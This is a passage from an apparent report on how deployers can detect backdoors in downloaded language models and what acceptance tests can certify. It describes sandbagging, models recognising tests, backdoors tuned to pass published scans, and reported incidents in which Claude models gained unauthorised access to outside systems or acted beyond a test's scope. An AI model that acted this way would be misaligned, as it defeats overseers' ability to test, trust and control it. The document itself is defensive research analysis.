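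An AI agent can also investigate a model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 the fine-tuning data, the models before and after fine-tuning, and tools for running tests. In one case, the agent worked out a cipher from the training examples, asked both models a harmful question in that cipher, and got a harmful answer only from the fine-tuned one. The agent gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10.

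The agent caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a 1% false alarm rate when it had all its tools, 1.4% when it could only question the models, and 19.4% when it could only run a standard benchmark of harmful requests. A deployer could expect results closer to the last two figures, since deployers rarely have the training data.

The 56.2% figure is also fragile. The false alarm rate was measured on 100 audits of five harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. With no false alarms allowed, the detection rate fell to 6.2%. A simpler set of tools, which still included the data, caught 45.3% with no false alarms.

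### What a deployer can supply

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect model | Whether a deployer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner | A final test for the hidden behaviour | Yes, for fixed responses and insecure code |
| Linear probe | Contrasting texts about the suspected behaviour | Yes, but not triggered prompts to check it |
| High-temperature sampling | A way to recognise the harmful action | Only for actions it can anticipate |
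| Command monitor | A classifier for suspicious commands | Yes |
| Activation matching | A trusted model | Sometimes |
| Reading weight changes | A trusted earlier version and about five clean fine-tunes | Mainly for models that a third party modified |
| Crosscoder | A second model | Yes, but it must check many features |
| Weight-movement audit | The base model, the training recipe and clean data | Rarely |
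| Auditing agent at 56.2% | The fine-tuning data and the earlier model | For fine-tuning by its own customers |

Whether a deployer has a trusted earlier version depends on whom it distrusts. A deployer that trusts the supplier but downloaded a copy someone else modified can compare that copy with the supplier's original. If it distrusts the supplier, the supplier's base model is a poor reference because it may contain the same backdoor. A model from another supplier avoids this problem but differs from the suspect model in many harmless ways.

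Egler and colleagues designed their agent for companies that let customers fine-tune models through an interface. A deployer that offers this service sees the customers' data and has the model from before fine-tuning, so it can audit the customers' changes much better than the supplier's.

To check the supplier's own training, the practical options are the scanner, probes, high-temperature sampling, a monitor, and comparison with another supplier's model. They rely on different traces, so using several makes sense. The undetectability theorems show that none can rule out every backdoor. If one recovers a trigger, the deployer can use that trigger to edit the backdoor out of the weights.

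### How far a clean scan lowers suspicion

Suppose 1% of the models a deployer might download have a backdoor. Nobody has measured the true share, so this is only an assumption. The scanner missed 5 of 41 poisoned models, or 12.2%. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean scan has a backdoor is

(0.01 × 0.122) / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0012.

A clean scan lowers the risk that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. Among 10,000 models, 100 would have backdoors, and the scanner would catch about 88 of them. The other 12 would pass, as would the 9,900 clean models. If 10% of models had backdoors, a clean scan would lower the risk to about 1.3%.

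This calculation assumes that real backdoors are as easy to find as Microsoft's. If only half are that easy to find and the scanner misses all the others, the overall miss rate is 0.5 × 0.122 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.561, and a clean scan lowers the risk from 1% to only 0.56%. If only a tenth are that easy to find, the risk falls to 0.91%. A supplier that plants a backdoor can also run the published method itself and keep changing the model until it passes, in which case a clean scan is almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

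A positive result also needs care, because 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the scanner would flag about 495 of 9,900 clean models alongside the 88 with backdoors, so only 15% of its alarms would be correct.

The deployer can check an alarm, however, because the scanner returns the string that caused it. In one clean Llama model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the answers so similar that the model came close to the alarm threshold. Someone reading those answers could judge whether the phrase had merely changed the subject or had triggered harmful behaviour.

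## What an acceptance test can certify

After retraining and scanning a model, a deployer runs a set of checks, the acceptance test, before deciding whether to put the model into use. How much a pass proves depends on the claim. A thousand clean results can be good evidence about how the model handles ordinary customers' requests but almost no evidence about whether it has a backdoor.

### The 3/n bound

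Let *p* be the share of inputs on which the model fails, where a failure is anything the deployer has decided not to accept. If the deployer draws *n* test inputs independently, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

After *n* tests without a failure, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996.

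If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence. On a service that handles a million requests a week, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a week. The attempted upload that Cohere reported occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and it takes about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that a behaviour is rarer than one in 100,000.

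| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% |

The tests have to be independent. If a deployer runs 100 prompts ten times each and sees no failures, but each prompt either always fails or never does, the deployer has effectively run only 100 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.3%.

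The limit also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*), so missing half the failures doubles the limit. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) repeatedly refined a monitor that looks for cheating by models in its tests, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because some cheating may go undetected.

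Repeated testing can also mislead a deployer. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a round. If the deployer retrains the model after each failed round without changing its failure rate, the chance that it passes within ten rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The deployer can avoid this by holding back a set of tests to use only once, at the end.

### Inputs the tests leave out

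The bound covers only the distribution of inputs that the deployer sampled. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of input *x* in the tests, *q*′(*x*) its share in real use, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the model fails on it. If no input is more than *r* times as common in use as in the tests, then

Σₓ *q*′(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *r* Σₓ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

so the failure rate in use is below 3*r*/*n*. With *r* = 10, 1,000 clean tests guarantee only that it is below 3%. An attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can send it as often as they like, while the tests almost never contain it. In that case *r* is so large that the guarantee is worthless.

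Random testing will not find a long, specific trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token sequences, which would take a deployer about four years to try at a million tests a second. Trying every five-token sequence would take about 10 billion years. A backdoor can therefore work every time for the attacker even though the failure rate on random text is far too low for the deployer to measure.

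Triggers with an ordinary meaning are easier to hit because a deployer can deliberately vary the date, language, client and available tools. If it runs 300 tests with the date set to each of the next ten years, only 3,000 in total, and finds no failures, it can put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for each year. These tests would probably expose a simple backdoor that activates in a given year, but not one that requires both a particular year and a particular customer.

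### Forecasting rare behaviour

A deployer can run 300,000 tests if each is a short answer, but perhaps not if each takes an agent an hour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from fewer prompts. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. If a prompt's elicitation probability is 0.001, one test of it will almost always look safe, but if 1,000 people send it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a bad answer.

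A few prompts with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for much of the risk, and a larger deployment is likely to include more extreme ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Under fairly general statistical assumptions, −ln *Q*(*n*) should fall as a power of *n*, so every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. The method estimates that factor from the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extends the trend to larger *n*.

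Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. If *Q* is this probability threshold, −ln *Q* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which multiplies it by about 0.75. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, −ln *Q* falls to 5.18 at one in 10,000 and 3.89 at one in 100,000. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000 is e^(−3.89), or about 0.02.

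Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

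Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability of a specific answer in one pass, so a deployer could use the method with little compute. But the deployer must name the behaviour in advance, and the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt. A backdoor is an extreme case, because if responses to ordinary prompts show no sign of the malicious action, a trend fitted to them cannot predict what the model will do when the trigger appears.

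### Elicitation by training

A model that shows no dangerous capability on a test may still have that capability in suppressed form. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with suppressed capabilities. They collected a strong and a weak model's answers to the same kinds of problem, then trained a model to give strong answers when a password appeared before and after the problem, and weak answers otherwise.

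The default password was an innocuous sentence that called the problem special and asked for careful reading. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers inserted a wrong password, such as a remark about catching a swordfish. This taught the model to respond to the right password, not just any odd sentence. An examiner who does not know the password sees only the model's weak answers.

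Fine-tuning on a few high-quality worked answers, without the password, often restored the full ability. It could also restore other abilities locked with the same password, and some locked with different passwords. Here the overlap between ordinary and triggered behaviour helps, because the new examples use the same skills as the locked answers.

Reinforcement learning often worked even when the researchers could only score the model's attempts and had no good answers to show it. But it needs some successes to reward. If a locked model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing a success. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that elicitation may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance when a model's hidden ability exceeds its examiners' own.

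UK AISI made the exercise adversarial in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (December 2025). Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. But training on a single correct answer consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less to a deployer, which mainly needs to know how capable the model is rather than why it first scored low.

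In both experiments, researchers had planted the concealment themselves. Censored Chinese models are a more natural test, because their suppliers trained them to withhold facts that examiners can check. Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on censored subjects, collected ten answers to each, and checked them against more than 1,500 facts. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, originally gave 26% of the facts across its ten answers to each question. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty, it gave 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so they could not have taught it those facts.

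Some results were harder to predict. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions, also made the models more truthful, while training on the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made them less truthful. Letting the model continue the *user's* side of a conversation had revealed secrets in earlier audits but failed here. A deployer should therefore try several elicitation methods, including ones that did poorly when others tested them on a planted secret.

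The researchers also tried three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B. Showing these models 16 truthful answers before the question, or having them continue plain text instead of a chat, greatly increased the number of correct facts. Because of the models' size, the researchers did not fine-tune them. No method removed every false answer from any model, even though the researchers knew the correct answers and could see what was missing. A deployer testing for dangerous capabilities has no such answers to compare against, so it cannot tell whether it has elicited everything the model can do.

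### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because an input looks like a test. The 3/*n* bound then does not apply to its behavior on inputs that don't look like tests.

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects in 900 of them that it is being tested. If only the other 100 resemble real use, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%.

The evidence that open-weight models recognise tests is indirect. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and co-authors found that simple probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An open-weight model's activations can therefore contain information that an input looks like a test, but this does not show that the model behaves better when tested. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*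 (2026) reports that UK AISI had found models able to underperform deliberately when prompted to, but had no evidence as of January that they did so spontaneously.

A deployer can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from its own logged traffic instead of invented scenarios. It can also check the model's reasoning for mentions of testing and report those cases separately. The model may still recognise a test without mentioning it, so the deployer can look for signs of recognition in the activations, suppress them and see whether the answers change. Suppliers of closed models usually do not give customers the access this requires.

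### When the developer assesses its own model

Anthropic knows how it trained its models, which puts it far ahead of any deployer of someone else's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The argument that the models have no severe hidden misalignment across all situations has four supports:

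- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong
- a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models
- an assessment of the finished models' behaviour

A deployer can reproduce only the last of these, though it may also have experience with the supplier's earlier releases. The report makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the category closest to a backdoor. It argues that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

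METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers also thought that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

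The review was limited because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although Anthropic made no redactions. An assurance based on a model's limited capability also may not hold for the next model, which may be more capable.

In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since a model that recognises the tests can make them less likely to detect misalignment. METR would have been less confident in Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. A deployer can take a little reassurance from a popular open-weight model's record elsewhere, but nobody sees all the ways people use a downloaded model, and a backdoor aimed at one company might never activate at another.

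Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. Cotra adds that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark. A deployer that retrains a model against a published safety test has the same problem with its own results, which is another reason to keep some tests out of the training.

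### Four claims a deployer might want to make

The easiest claim to support is about **average behaviour in a stated use**, such as "in customer chats like last month's, fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful". The deployer needs a random sample of such chats, a reliable grader and about 3,000 tests with no failures. If it decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs about 4,700 tests, and for two failures about 6,300. It has to test the exact version it will serve, with the same quantisation, adapter and system prompt. A deployer running the model on its own machines can meet all these requirements. The tests no longer support the claim once the model changes or customers start using it for something else.

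A deployer can also certify **a capability ceiling after a stated effort**. The certificate would give the best score anyone reached on a task and the prompting methods, number of training examples and amount of computing they used. The effort should at least match what a likely attacker could manage. The deployer should concentrate on prompting if it keeps the weights private, and include fine-tuning and relearning tests on the retrained model if it ships them. To check that its methods work, it can hide a known ability behind a password in a copy of the model and see whether its examiners recover it.

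Most deployers could run this acceptance test for ordinary skills. For biology or hacking, they may need outside experts to write demonstrations and judge the results. The test can never certify an absolute limit on what a model can do, because someone with more money, better examples or a newer method may draw out more ability.

To certify the **absence of a known backdoor**, the deployer needs the trigger, whether from the supplier, an outside researcher or its own scan. It can then insert the trigger into thousands of realistic requests. If 3,000 triggered requests produce no malicious action, the attack success rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Even a rate just below 0.1% may be too high if an attacker can try many times.

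The tests should vary the wording around the trigger, its position, the language and the task, and include altered versions of the trigger itself. They should also include a little further training, because safety retraining can stop a malicious action without removing the model's ability to recognise the trigger. A deployer who knows the trigger can run all of these tests, and can repeat them on the original model to confirm that they would have caught the backdoor. The results give no evidence about other backdoors in the same model.

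No realistic test can establish that a model has no backdoor, because there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A mathematical proof covering all of them would suffice, but it would require an exact definition of harmful behaviour, which nobody has for open-ended text. The undetectability theorems show that, for some kinds of network, no efficient examination of the weights can reveal a well-hidden backdoor. The deployer could train a new model itself, with its own code, random numbers and carefully checked data, but it would lose the advantage of downloading one, and poisoned text might still slip past the checks.

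The deployer can instead make a narrower claim, listing the scans it ran, the triggers and actions it looked for, and how often the same scans find backdoors the deployer planted. How much this record lowers suspicion depends on how closely the planted backdoors resemble those an attacker would use, and nobody can measure that resemblance.

### Signed files and training records

A signature on a model file lets anyone with the supplier's public key check that the file is the one the supplier released. The supplier computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with the matching private key. A valid signature rules out tampering between the supplier and the deployer, provided the public key is genuine and nobody has stolen the private key. It does not show that the model is free of backdoors, because a supplier can sign a model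 that has one.

Retraining a model, merging an adapter or quantising the weights produces a new file that the supplier's signature does not cover. The deployer can prevent anyone from quietly substituting an untested version by recording the hash of the file that passed its acceptance test and serving only that file. The hash does not cover the system prompt or the connected tools, so the deployer has to record those too.

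Training records might include the datasets, code, settings, random numbers and intermediate checkpoints. An outsider could use them to search the data for poisoned examples, retrain part of the model for comparison, or apply inspection methods that require the training recipe. But a deployer has to take the supplier's word for these records unless someone can check that the recorded training produces the released weights. Even verified records would not show how the trained model behaves, since honest training on harmless data can produce tendencies that nobody intended. Records therefore help a deployer decide whom to trust and what to test, but they do not replace any of the tests.

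### Limits on what the model can reach

A deployer does not need to certify some behaviours if it can make them impossible or harmless. For example, if the payment system, rather than the model, limits an assistant to $50 per refund and $2,000 per day, the assistant can lose at most $2,000 a day in refunds on any input, including one that contains an unknown trigger. The 3/*n* bound cannot guarantee this because it covers only the inputs the deployer sampled.

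Removing a permission also shortens the list of behaviours the deployer has to test for. An agent with no outside connection cannot upload files to a stranger's server, and an agent that can only read a database cannot delete it. For actions the product needs, the deployer can require a person's approval, though that works only if the person reads what they approve.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that became a real incident because the model had internet access. UK AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

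Limits can fail too, so they need their own acceptance test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

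A deployer should therefore not rely on a setting or an instruction to keep the network closed. It can test the network from inside the agent's environment by using every tool the agent has to try to reach an outside server that the deployer controls, and repeat the test after each configuration change. The tools and connections are few enough to check one by one, unlike the prompts that might contain a trigger.

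Restricting a model's permissions cannot contain harm from the product's intended output, such as insecure code or a wrong answer to a customer. The deployer still needs to test the model's behaviour and check those outputs separately.
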